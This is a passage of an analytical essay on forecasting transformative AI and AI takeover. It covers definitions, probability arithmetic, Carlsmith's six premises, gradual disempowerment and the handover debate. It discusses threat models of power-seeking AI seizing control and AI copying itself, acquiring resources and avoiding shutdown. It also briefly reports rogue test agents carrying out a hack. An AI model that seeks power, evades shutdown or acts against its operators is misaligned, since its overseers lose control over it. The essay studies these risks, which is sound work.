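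The World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026) uses "transformative" for something much closer to the lower figure. In its transformative scenario, global productivity growth rises from 0.8% to about 2.7% a year, which would make the 2030s the strongest decade for growth since the 1970s. Muehlhauser warned about this kind of mismatch, because people who talk about a "fourth industrial revolution" usually mean a far smaller change than Open Philanthropy did.

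The date is ambiguous too. Muehlhauser thought that AI's effects might be "locked in" decades before most of them happened, as the industrial revolution's may have been by 1810. "Transformative AI by 2040" could therefore mean that AI will have transformed the world by 2040, or only that the transformation will be locked in by then.

Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, define transformative AI as AI that replaces people in at least half of economically useful work. But when they surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018, they asked when it would be feasible for AI to do half of the tasks people are paid for. The forecasts are therefore about what AI could do, rather than whether it has replaced people. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of AI being able to do half of the tasks within 10 years, 90% within 25 years and 99% within 50 years.

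In the essay for Forethought, Toby Ord gives three examples of the threshold: AI that could take over if it were misaligned, AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, *or* AI that has doubled the rate of technological progress. For his own probability curve, he drops the example about employment and joins the other two with "and". He calls this definition loose, but the change of conjunction can matter a lot. For any two events,

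P(*A* or *B*) + P(*A* and *B*) = P(*A*) + P(*B*).

Suppose a forecaster gives a 45% chance to AI that could take over by 2040 and a 35% chance to doubled technological progress, with a 30% chance of both. The probability of transformative AI is then 50% if the definition requires either outcome and 30% if it requires both. Ord's median of 2038 implies slightly better than even odds by 2040. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five.

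| Definition | Ability or effect | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do half of the tasks people are paid for | Ability | Even chance by 2028 (conference survey, 2018) |
| AI can automate essentially all the human work that speeds up science and technology | Ability | About 50% by 2060 (Karnofsky, 2021) |
| AI could take over if misaligned, and is doubling the rate of progress | Both | Even chance by 2038 (Ord, 2026) |
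| World output beats its record by over 15% in a year | Effect | 3.8% by 2070 (superforecasters, 2022) |

The second row comes from Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI*, and the last from the superforecaster survey that Hadshar describes. Since the respondents and dates differ, the definitions may explain only part of the gaps.

### Adoption, growth and jobs

Transformative AI hasn't arrived by the definitions based on economic effects. Fewer than a fifth of American firms use AI, according to the World Bank. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) puts US growth at 2.4% a year between 2021 and 2025, which is unremarkable. The evidence on jobs is mixed. One study cited in the paper found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to other workers. A Danish study found a similar decline but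 no link to whether firms had adopted AI.

Karger and colleagues also collected forecasts from economists, AI experts, superforecasters and the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The average economist gave a 14% chance to a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Even in that scenario, the median economist expected the US economy to grow by only 3.5% a year in the late 2040s. The AI experts' median was 5.3%, and no group came near 30%. Economists most often cited slow adoption as the reason, since electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to measurably affect productivity. However, the survey displayed past growth rates prominently, which may have pulled the answers towards them.

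Other forecasters expect far more. In June 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020) gave a 58% chance of at least 30% growth in one of the 15 years after human-level AI. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2026) fitted a model to the history of world output and found an explosion "all but inevitable", with a median date of 2047. On this view, the steady growth of the past two centuries doesn't reliably predict future growth.

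Most of the disagreement among economists seems to be about what powerful AI would do to the economy. When Karger and colleagues broke down the total variance of the economists' growth forecasts for 2030, disagreement about how fast AI will improve made up 0.3%, and disagreement about its effects at a given speed made up 16%. Nearly all the rest was individual economists' own uncertainty. Some of the 16% may come from economists who imagined different abilities when they read the same scenario, but the gap between the two figures is large. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, similarly argue that the debate over whether AGI would transform society depends mainly on people's views of history and technological change, which expertise in AI can't settle. When a forecast combines AI's abilities and effects in one number, readers can't see that people disagree mostly about the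 effects.

### Scott Alexander's two estimates

The blogger Scott Alexander separates AI capability from deployment in his 2026 Astral Codex Ten post *My AI Opinions*. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. The "diffusion gap" is the time from AGI until AI actually does half of those jobs. He gives a 25% chance that this gap is shorter than 3 years and a 50% chance that it is shorter than 10.

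Some readers confused the two estimates. One commenter at Astral Codex Ten took the 25% as a forecast that employment in knowledge work would be collapsing by the end of 2027, and offered a bet. Others pointed out the difference between what AI is able to do and what it is actually used for. One multiplied 25% by 25% and got a 1 in 16 chance, or about 6%, that AI would replace half of knowledge work positions by 2030. Another got the same figure but wasn't sure that the odds could be multiplied that way.

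That doubt was justified. AGI by the end of 2027 and a gap of under three years would be enough to reach the milestone by the end of 2030, but neither is necessary. AGI could arrive in 2028 with a gap of one year. If *T* is the date of AGI and *D* is the gap, the calculation has to include every combination that meets the deadline:

P(*T* + *D* ≤ 2030) = sum over *t* of P(*T* = *t*) × P(*D* ≤ 2030 − *t*).

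This assumes that the date and the gap are independent. Drawing straight lines between Alexander's figures gives about 8%, so the commenters' estimate was only slightly too low. The same method works for 2040. Alexander gives no figure for gaps longer than ten years, so the table extends the last of these lines.

| AGI arrives | Probability | Years left by the end of 2040 | Chance that it spreads in time | Product |
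|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2027 | 25% | About 13 | 61% | 15% |
| 2028 to 2034 | 25% | 6 to 13 | 48% | 12% |
| 2035 to 2040 | 14% | 0 to 6 | 21% | 3% |
| Total | 64% | | | 30% |

Alexander's estimates therefore imply a 64% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge work jobs by 2040, and a 30% chance that it will be doing half of them by then. The date AGI arrives and the gap between capability and adoption may well be related. Alexander argues that very capable AI could organise its own adoption, so whatever brings AGI early might also shorten the gap. If the earliest arrivals always came with the shortest gaps, the 30% would rise to 43%.

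According to a footnote, the timelines assume no catastrophe such as a nuclear war and no international pause on AI research. Yet Alexander gives a well-designed pause between the United States and China about a 40% chance of happening at some point, so an unconditional forecast for 2040 should be lower. His most likely scenario has AI automating more than half of "jobs" by the late 2030s, which is a much stronger claim than one limited to "knowledge work". Neither version implies that half of workers would be unemployed. As one commenter noted, if total output grew tenfold, people doing a tenth of the work would have as much to do as they do now.

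### The outcomes in between

Many forecasters now think an intermediate outcome is the most likely. In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that 53% of the experts who answered both waves of its question gave their highest probability to AI being the "technology of the century", up from 38% in the first wave. This outcome is one level below the part of the scale that includes agriculture.

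Suppose a forecaster called Hannah makes a table of the furthest points the world might have reached by 31 December 2040. If a future fits two rows, she puts it in the lower one. Her probabilities are illustrative.

| Outcome | Probability | AI can do half of paid work | Technological progress has doubled | World output has grown over 15% in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is still mainly an assistant | 20% | No | No | No |
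| Strong ability, slow adoption | 30% | Yes | No | No |
| Faster science, ordinary output and wages | 10% | No | Yes | No |
| A boom in a few countries or sectors | 15% | Yes | No | No |
| Best year of world growth between 5% and 15% | 15% | Yes | Yes | No |
| Best year of world growth above 15% | 10% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Total for "yes"** | | **70%** | **35%** | **10%** |

**Strong ability, slow adoption.** In this future, AI could do most people's jobs at a similar cost, but the law still requires a human doctor or accountant to sign off on the work, and most firms haven't reorganised. This scenario meets Karnofsky's detailed definition but fails every test based on growth. Alexander expects something close to it for part of the 2030s. His median estimate is four years from AGI to AI that outdoes the top human geniuses, so in most of his scenarios superhuman AI exists before human-level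 AI has finished spreading.

**Faster science, ordinary output and wages.** AI might double the rate of discovery in medicine and materials without being able to do half of paid work. Clinical trials and new factories would still take years, so output and wages might hardly change by 2040. This scenario would qualify as transformative under one of Ord's examples but not under the definition in the 2018 survey.

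**A boom in a few countries or sectors.** The World Bank reports that low-income countries had less than 0.1% of the world's data centre capacity in mid-2025. A world average can hide a local boom for a surprisingly long time. If countries that produce 5% of world output grow by 20% a year while the rest grow by 3%, world growth in the first year is

0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 3% = 3.85%.

It doesn't pass 5% until the eighth year, when those countries' economies have already more than tripled. A boom in a few sectors can stay hidden even longer. As their products get cheaper, spending tends to shift to work that AI hasn't changed, such as personal care, and that work's slow growth holds back the average.

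Hannah finds the comparison with the industrial revolution harder to apply. She counts the last row as a clear yes and the first two as a clear no, but the three in between are arguable. (The industrial revolution itself began as a boom in a few countries.) Her answer is therefore anywhere from 10% to 50%. For Ord's example about employment, she thinks half of all people would be permanently unemployable in 50% of the futures in the last row, 20% of those in the row above it and none of the others, which gives 5% + 3% = 8%.

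Hannah's probability of transformative AI by 2040 therefore runs from 8% to 70%, depending on the definition.

### Thresholds for world growth

World output is one of the easier effects to turn into a question that a judge can settle:

> Will the World Bank's estimate of inflation-adjusted world output for any year up to 2040 be more than 15% above its estimate for every earlier year?

Comparing output with every earlier year keeps a recovery from counting as a boom. World output rose by about 6% in 2021, for example, but it had fallen the year before, so it ended only about 3% above its 2019 level. The rule should also specify a backup data source to the World Bank, whether a later revision can reverse the result, and how to convert currencies, because the usual methods differ in how much weight they give fast-growing poorer countries. Even then, the measure could lose its meaning. In the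 survey by Karger and colleagues, summarized in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, some respondents doubted that US GDP would still be relevant in a radically changed world, and some wondered whether it would include economic activity in space.

Hannah answers the question for four thresholds and three deadlines. These numbers are also illustrative.

| World output beats its record in one year by more than | By 2035 | By 2040 | By 2060 |
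|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| 10% | 5% | 15% | 38% |
| 15% | 3% | 10% | 30% |
| 30% | 1% | 4% | 20% |

Her probabilities fall as the threshold rises and increase as the deadline gets later, as they should. They also agree with her list of outcomes. She gives a 25% chance of growth above 5% by 2040 and a 10% chance of growth above 15%, and the difference of 15 percentage points matches the probability she gave in her list to a best year between those two thresholds.

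Another check finds a mistake. Hannah gives human-level AI a 60% chance by the end of 2045, and she had planned to borrow the 58% from Metaculus for the chance that growth of at least 30% follows within 15 years. Together these imply at least

0.60 × 0.58 = 35%

for such growth by the end of 2060, but her table says 20%. If she stands by the 20% and the 60%, she can give such growth at most a one-in-three chance of following human-level AI. She has to decide which of the three figures she believes least, and the economists' arguments about slow adoption might persuade her that it is the 58%.

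Published averages can fail checks like these too. In the 2018 survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, the mean forecast was 61 years for a single system able to do 90% of human tasks, and 65 years for a collection of narrower systems that could do them together. The second milestone can't come later, because a single system with all those abilities would also satisfy it. The medians, 32.5 and 25 years, are in the right order. A few extreme answers can distort a mean. The researchers also had to leave out people who thought a milestone would never happen, and the number of these people differed between questions.

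### Whether anyone cares about the weaker levels

People fear that AI will destroy their livelihoods or end human control, or they hope that it will cure most diseases and abolish poverty. Few feel as strongly about 5% growth, so forecasting the lower rows of Hannah's table can seem like a distraction. It could even mislead people if they hear that "transformative AI" has arrived, notice that life goes on much as before, and stop worrying about anything stronger.

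That last danger is a good reason to call the lower level "growth above 5%" rather than "transformative AI". But the weaker levels matter a great deal to some people. In the economists' rapid scenario, US growth never reaches 5%, yet the share of adults working or looking for work falls from about 62% to 55% by 2050. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of that decline, or about 10 million jobs, to AI. A labour minister would want to know about this future even though it falls short of the lowest threshold in the table.

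Passing a lower level is also evidence that growth will reach a higher one. Hannah gives growth above 15% by 2040 a 10% chance, but if she learned only that growth would pass 5% by then, she would raise this to 10 / 25 = 40%. A year of 6% growth would be a strong warning if growth builds up gradually. If it jumped from 3% to 30% in a year or two, the warning would come too late to be much use.

The objection is much stronger for Ord's first example. AI that could take over if it were misaligned might exist while the world economy is growing by 3% a year, perhaps inside a company that hasn't released it. The growth table wouldn't show this, so Hannah's 4% probability of explosive growth by 2040 shouldn't reassure someone worried about such AI. They need a separate question about what AI can do.

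## Worked example: AI takeover

Hannah's growth table couldn't show whether AI might seize power. Suppose the government that asked about transformative AI also wants the probability of an AI takeover by 2100. Some cases are easy to sort. If AI systems captured every army and power grid and nobody could ever stop them, that would be a takeover, whereas an AI that sorts e-mail is not one. Other cases are harder:

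- Thousands of AI agents ignore their instructions for a week before engineers shut them down.
- Elections continue, but AI makes nearly all the large decisions and no politician understands them.
- A dictator rules the world with an obedient robot army.
- Most people vote to let AI run the world economy.

Changing one feature at a time in these cases turns up five scales.

| Scale | Mild end | Severe end |
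|---|---|---|
| Control lost | AI runs one company's accounts | AI decides everything of importance |
| Reversibility | Engineers switch it off within an hour | Nobody can ever take control back |
| Speed | Several centuries | A day |
| Consent | An informed majority chose it | Nearly everyone resisted it |
| Survival | Everyone lives well | Everyone is dead |

Even with three levels on each of the five scales, there are 3⁵ = 243 combinations, so two people who say "takeover" could easily mean different ones.

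Control by AI covers a wider range than it seems. The philosopher Magnus Vinding observes in *What does a future dominated by AI imply?* that an elected government is "mostly in power" in its country, while even North Korea's government falls well short of absolute power. AI with either amount of power could count as dominant. At the low end of that range, IST's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* reports that respondents were very confident AI would operate outside human control within ten years. An unsupervised trading program would meet a literal reading of that threshold.

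The speed of an AI takeover matters mainly because the forecast has a deadline of 2100. Vinding notes that AI could come to dominate over many decades or even centuries, in which case the process might be half finished by then.

The February summit survey combined two points on the scale for survival by asking about extinction and permanent disempowerment together, from any cause. The median answer was 25%, the middle half ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. Some of that spread came from the wording. One respondent counted disempowerment only if few or none of humanity's values survived, and excluded a future in which people deliberately empower a successor species. Another wondered how much control most people have over their own time even today.

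Takeover and extinction can also have very different probabilities. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guesses that an AI takeover would have about a 25% chance of leading to literal human extinction.

### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) divides one kind of AI takeover by 2070 into a sequence of premises. The AI systems it considers outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy and persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what gaining power would do for them. Carlsmith gives each premise a probability that assumes the earlier premises are true.

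| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than ones that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This permanently disempowers almost all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
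| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith put the overall probability at about 5% in 2021 and raised it to more than 10% in May 2022. Using low and high estimates for the premises gave a range from about 1% to about 40%. To guard against the multiple-stage fallacy, Carlsmith also tried a version with only three premises. The result was again about 5%, but someone who already has a number in mind can easily reproduce it.

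The last three rows are nested thresholds. A trillion dollars is roughly the cost of six hurricanes like Katrina, and Carlsmith cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Disempowerment is a much higher threshold, and its probability is less than half as high. The difference, about 8 percentage points, is the chance that power-seeking AI does at least a trillion dollars of damage without permanently disempowering humanity.

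Carlsmith's total excludes AI that gives power to the wrong people and any loss of power that people choose. Carlsmith calls the total a lower bound even for power-seeking AI, because a catastrophe could happen even if some of the premises are false. Accounting for this would add one or two percentage points, by Carlsmith's estimate. The 5% therefore can't be compared directly with the summit's 25%, which covers a longer period and any cause of extinction or disempowerment.

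### Losing some control

The mildest of the intermediate outcomes is a temporary or local loss of control. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) mentions a hack by hundreds of rogue OpenAI test agents in July. If a forecasting question set no minimum size or duration for "loss of control", an incident like this could already resolve it as yes. Carlsmith thinks it plausible that AI systems will steal money, seize infrastructure or manipulate people on a large scale, and that people will contain the damage. Such failures might lead to product recalls, new laws and international agreements, so a serious incident could make a permanent takeover less likely. But it would also be evidence that AI systems seek power, so a forecaster has to weigh both.

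In gradual disempowerment, people lose influence little by little as they come to depend on AI in business, government and culture, without any AI system seizing power. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described something like this at a Federal Reserve event in July 2025, after discussing misuse and rogue AI. According to The Washington Times (2025), Altman said people might have to rely on AI they can't understand, and that society could veer off course "without a drop of malevolence from anyone". *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that the historian Yuval Noah Harari similarly fears that within 5 to 20 years, people will no longer understand finance, politics or science.

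Under Bales' definition, this isn't a takeover, because no AI actively seizes power. Yet people could end up with as little control as they would have after a coup. They also might not lose control on any particular date, so a judge would need a test to apply on a given day, such as whether a government can still overrule its AI systems and manage without them for a month.

A third possibility is that a small group rules through AI, so most people lose control to other people rather than to AI. The summit's organisers listed "AI-enabled human takeover" and takeover by misaligned AI as separate risks. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted the field to put more resources into the first, while the average response leaned slightly towards putting fewer into the second. Their forecasts don't reflect this distinction, because it is unclear whether "human disempowerment" includes a world dictatorship.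 The boundary between the two risks is also vague, since a dictator who follows AI advice without understanding it may gradually become a figurehead.

### Voluntary delegation

People might also hand control to AI on purpose. In November 2026, the heads of several AI companies argued publicly about whether people should do so. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would hand authority to superintelligent AI and in many cases should. Mills also cited Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". Amodei had also said there would be many cases in which people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that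 people "should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", and Altman also spoke up for human agency.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. According to Castro, Amodei said the report had blurred the difference between AI governing society, which he opposes, and AI completing a task from start to finish, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He wanted AI to remain subject to democratic processes. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that Amodei also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Axios stood by its original story. Connor Williams (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that it is still reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a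 handover.

What Amodei believes is a question of fact, but the difference between governing and completing a task is vague. A driverless car completes a task, and an AI that writes a country's laws governs that country. An AI that sets interest rates or decides which patients get a transplant seems to do both. As in the heap paradox, handing over one more task never seems to turn a society governed by people into one governed by AI, but if people hand over every task of government, AI governs.

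Consent also comes in degrees. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told an audience at Harvard that many people in the industry accept a future run by AI because they "share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they think it good. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an employee of a large AI company who didn't prefer a handover but could see no other option once superintelligence existed. In *Being Against Handoverism*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes that he knows of no better alternative except not building superintelligence, because the others seem worse or unstable. Someone who accepts a handover for such reasons has consented only in a weak sense. Teslo also points out that it is hard to see what part the consent of most of humanity would play.

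Carlsmith sets a higher standard. He thinks sharing power with AI may turn out to be right, but that people should choose it deliberately and with full knowledge of what they are doing. A forecasting question based on this standard would need to specify who has to agree, how much they have to know, and whether they can change their minds. The last condition matters for a proposal by Scott Alexander, described by Teslo, in which people satisfy themselves that a godlike AI is fully aligned and then let it arrange the world as it sees fit. They might all agree at the time, but their grandchildren might be unable to reverse the decision.

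### A list for 2100

Suppose a forecaster called Ines lists the possible states of the world on 31 December 2100. Her probabilities are invented.

| Outcome | Probability | Most people have lost control through AI | AI is in control | AI seized control | AI has ended humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People are in control | 48% | No | No | No | No |
| A small group rules through AI | 10% | Yes | No | No | No |
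| An informed majority handed control to AI | 10% | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Gradual disempowerment | 15% | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| AI seized control and many people survive | 9% | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI seized control and nearly everyone is dead | 6% | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Something else has ended humanity | 2% | No | No | No | No |
| **Total for "yes"** | | **50%** | **40%** | **15%** | **6%** |

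The first row includes worlds where humans lost control for a while and regained it. Ines thinks there is a 60% chance of at least one large but temporary loss of control before 2100. A list of possible states on a single date can't show whether such a loss happened earlier, so she has to forecast it separately.

Her answer to the government's question could be any of the four totals. It is 15% under Bales' definition and 40% if "takeover" means AI has decisive control, however it gained that control.

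### Twenty-two people who disagreed

Definitions can't explain all of the disagreement about AI risk, as a study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues found. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes an "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in April and May 2023 with 11 sceptics and 11 people who were concerned about the danger. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The concerned group were all domain experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community.

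Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, made forecasts, and debated online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their minds the most. Most of these questions would be answered by 2030.

Everyone used the same definition of existential catastrophe: either human extinction, or a collapse that begins before 2100 and keeps world output below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million for at least a million years. A future in which AI rules forever but people live comfortably doesn't meet this definition, although Carlsmith would very probably call it an existential catastrophe if people hadn't chosen it.

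At the start, the concerned group's median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 25%, and the sceptics' was 0.10%. Eight weeks later, the figures were 20% and 0.12%. The debate doesn't fully explain the concerned group's small drop, since three of the six members who lowered their forecasts attributed this to the attention AI risk had begun to receive from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

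Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the gap. They found moderate evidence against the first, misunderstanding between the groups, since each could summarise the other's arguments well. Different expectations for the next few years explained little. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

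Expectations for the more distant future mattered more. Both groups thought it very likely that by 2100, AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains (the medians were 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group). But the concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The groups also disagreed about how often AI would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

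The fourth explanation was a difference in worldview. Sceptics tended to start by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned group started from the fact that many large mammals died out after humans arrived.

The groups' forecasts were much closer when the researchers asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the human population because of misaligned AI, and average human well-being below 4 out of 10. The concerned group's median was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%, so the concerned group's forecast was only a third higher. For an existential catastrophe by 2100, it had been more than 160 times the sceptics'.

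It is hard to tell how much of this came from the longer horizon and how much from the weaker threshold, because both changed at once. If the sceptics had spread their 30% evenly over the thousand years, about 2.3% would have fallen before 2100. That is still 19 times their 0.12%, so the wider set of outcomes might explain much of the change too. But the sceptics could have expected less risk in this century than in later ones. The researchers had also chosen people for their extreme views on the first question, so the two groups would probably have been closer on almost any other.

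The Forecasting Research Institute has acknowledged that the project's definition of "AI takeover" may not match people's intuitions about which futures are good or bad.

### The wrong stakes for the probability

People who use takeover forecasts sometimes combine the probability of crossing a weak threshold with the stakes of crossing a strong one. They can avoid this by multiplying each outcome's probability by the loss from that same outcome, as the pension fund did with its costs.

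Carlsmith's figures imply a 5.4% chance of permanent disempowerment and an 8.1% chance of more than $1 trillion of damage without disempowerment. Suppose, for illustration, that disempowerment is 100 times as bad as the lesser disaster.

| Calculation | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Each probability with its own loss | 0.081 × 1 + 0.054 × 100 = 5.5 |
| Probability of any $1 trillion disaster, with the loss from disempowerment | 0.135 × 100 = 13.5 |
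| Probability of disempowerment, with the loss from the lesser disaster | 0.054 × 1 = 0.05 |

The second row is about two and a half times too high, and the third is about a hundred times too low. The first mistake would be worse with Ines's list. Describing her 50% chance that most people lose control as the chance that AI ends humanity would exaggerate the latter more than eightfold.

The summit's median can be misread in the same way. A campaigner might say that AI safety leaders see a one-in-four chance that everyone dies, although the 25% also includes futures in which people survive without power. If a respondent's 25% consisted of 8% for extinction and 17% for disempowerment, the expected number of deaths from extinction in a population of 8 billion would be 640 million rather than 2 billion. This split is illustrative too, since the survey didn't ask respondents to divide their answers.

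Someone could reasonably think permanent disempowerment is as bad as extinction. They should then give both outcomes the same loss and say so, because readers who disagree can then substitute their own figure.

### Whether "doom or no doom" is good enough

Vinding (2024), in *Thoughts on AI pause*, criticises dividing the future into "doom", where humanity loses control of AI and dies out, and "non-doom", where it keeps control. Vinding argues that people in control of powerful AI could also cause suffering on an astronomical scale, so calling the first outcome bad and the second good isn't accurate "even to a first approximation". As evidence that the question is open, Vinding cites Brian Tomasik, another writer on reducing future suffering, who gives only a 52% chance that human-controlled AGI would lead to less suffering than uncontrolled AGI.

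A near-even probability like this doesn't show that the two kinds of future are equally dangerous. If uncontrolled AI would be much more powerful than any human government, its worst outcomes might also be much larger in scale. But Vinding's main point still holds, because a single figure for p(doom) doesn't measure how good or bad the remaining futures are.

Vinding accepts that a simple division may be useful for strategy and communication. One of the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration made a stronger case for it, seeing no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying, since both were "too damn high". This is clearly right for some decisions. A government that would fund more safety research at a 1% risk doesn't need to know whether the true figure is 25%, and it would waste time by waiting for a better definition. The sceptic also avoided the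 mismatch described above by attaching both probabilities to the same stated outcome.

The argument is weaker for policies that require large sacrifices. A ten-year halt to AI development might be justified at a risk of 20% but not at 0.12%. The argument fails when a policy moves probability from one bad outcome to another. Suppose governments could put all advanced AI into a single, heavily guarded project. Ines might think this would cut the chance that AI seizes control from 15% to 8%, but raise the chance that a small group rules through AI from 10% to 20%. If governments tracked only AI takeover, the project would look like a clear success, even though the total risk from both outcomes would rise from 25% to 28%.

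### Questions to ask instead

Ines can give the government a sequence of questions about the end of 2100. Each one assumes a yes to all the earlier ones.

| Question | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Is AI in control? | 40% | 40% |
| Did it gain control without the informed consent of a majority? | 75% | 30% |
| Did it seize control? | 50% | 15% |
| Are people unable to take control back? | 80% | 12% |
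| Is nearly everyone dead? | 50% | 6% |

The products match the totals in her list, and a minister can stop at whichever row matters to the decision. The table also lets the forecaster compare her estimates with other people's. She gives a seizure of control a 6 / 15 = 40% chance of ending humanity, while Greenblatt gives a 25% chance of extinction after a takeover. Before publishing, she could check whether she expects deadlier takeovers than Greenblatt does or is counting futures with a few survivors that he leaves out.

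Nobody can score most of these forecasts soon, and some can never be scored. After extinction, nobody would be left to score them, and nobody in 2100 could confirm that a collapse will last a million years. Ines therefore adds questions with a 2035 deadline, each tied to one of the scales or to the risk of rule by a small group.

| What it measures | Question for the end of 2035 |
|---|---|
| Ability to escape control | Has METR or a similar group reported that an AI system can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown? |
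| Control lost | Has AI acting against its operators' instructions caused over $10 billion of damage in one year? |
| Reversibility | Has a national government tried for more than a year to shut down such a system and failed? |
| Consent | Has a country given AI a legal power that no official can overrule, without a referendum? |
| Survival | Has AI acting against its operators' instructions killed more than 10,000 people? |
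| Rule by a small group | Has a leader used AI-controlled weapons to close a national legislature? |

These questions still need rules for borderline cases. The rule for the second question, for example, has to specify who estimates the damage and how to count cases where an operator's instructions were unclear. To show how fast she expects change, Ines can answer the same six questions for 2050 and 2075. The government has much less time to prepare if she expects most of the yeses between 2035 and 2050 than if she expects them to be spread over the rest of the century.
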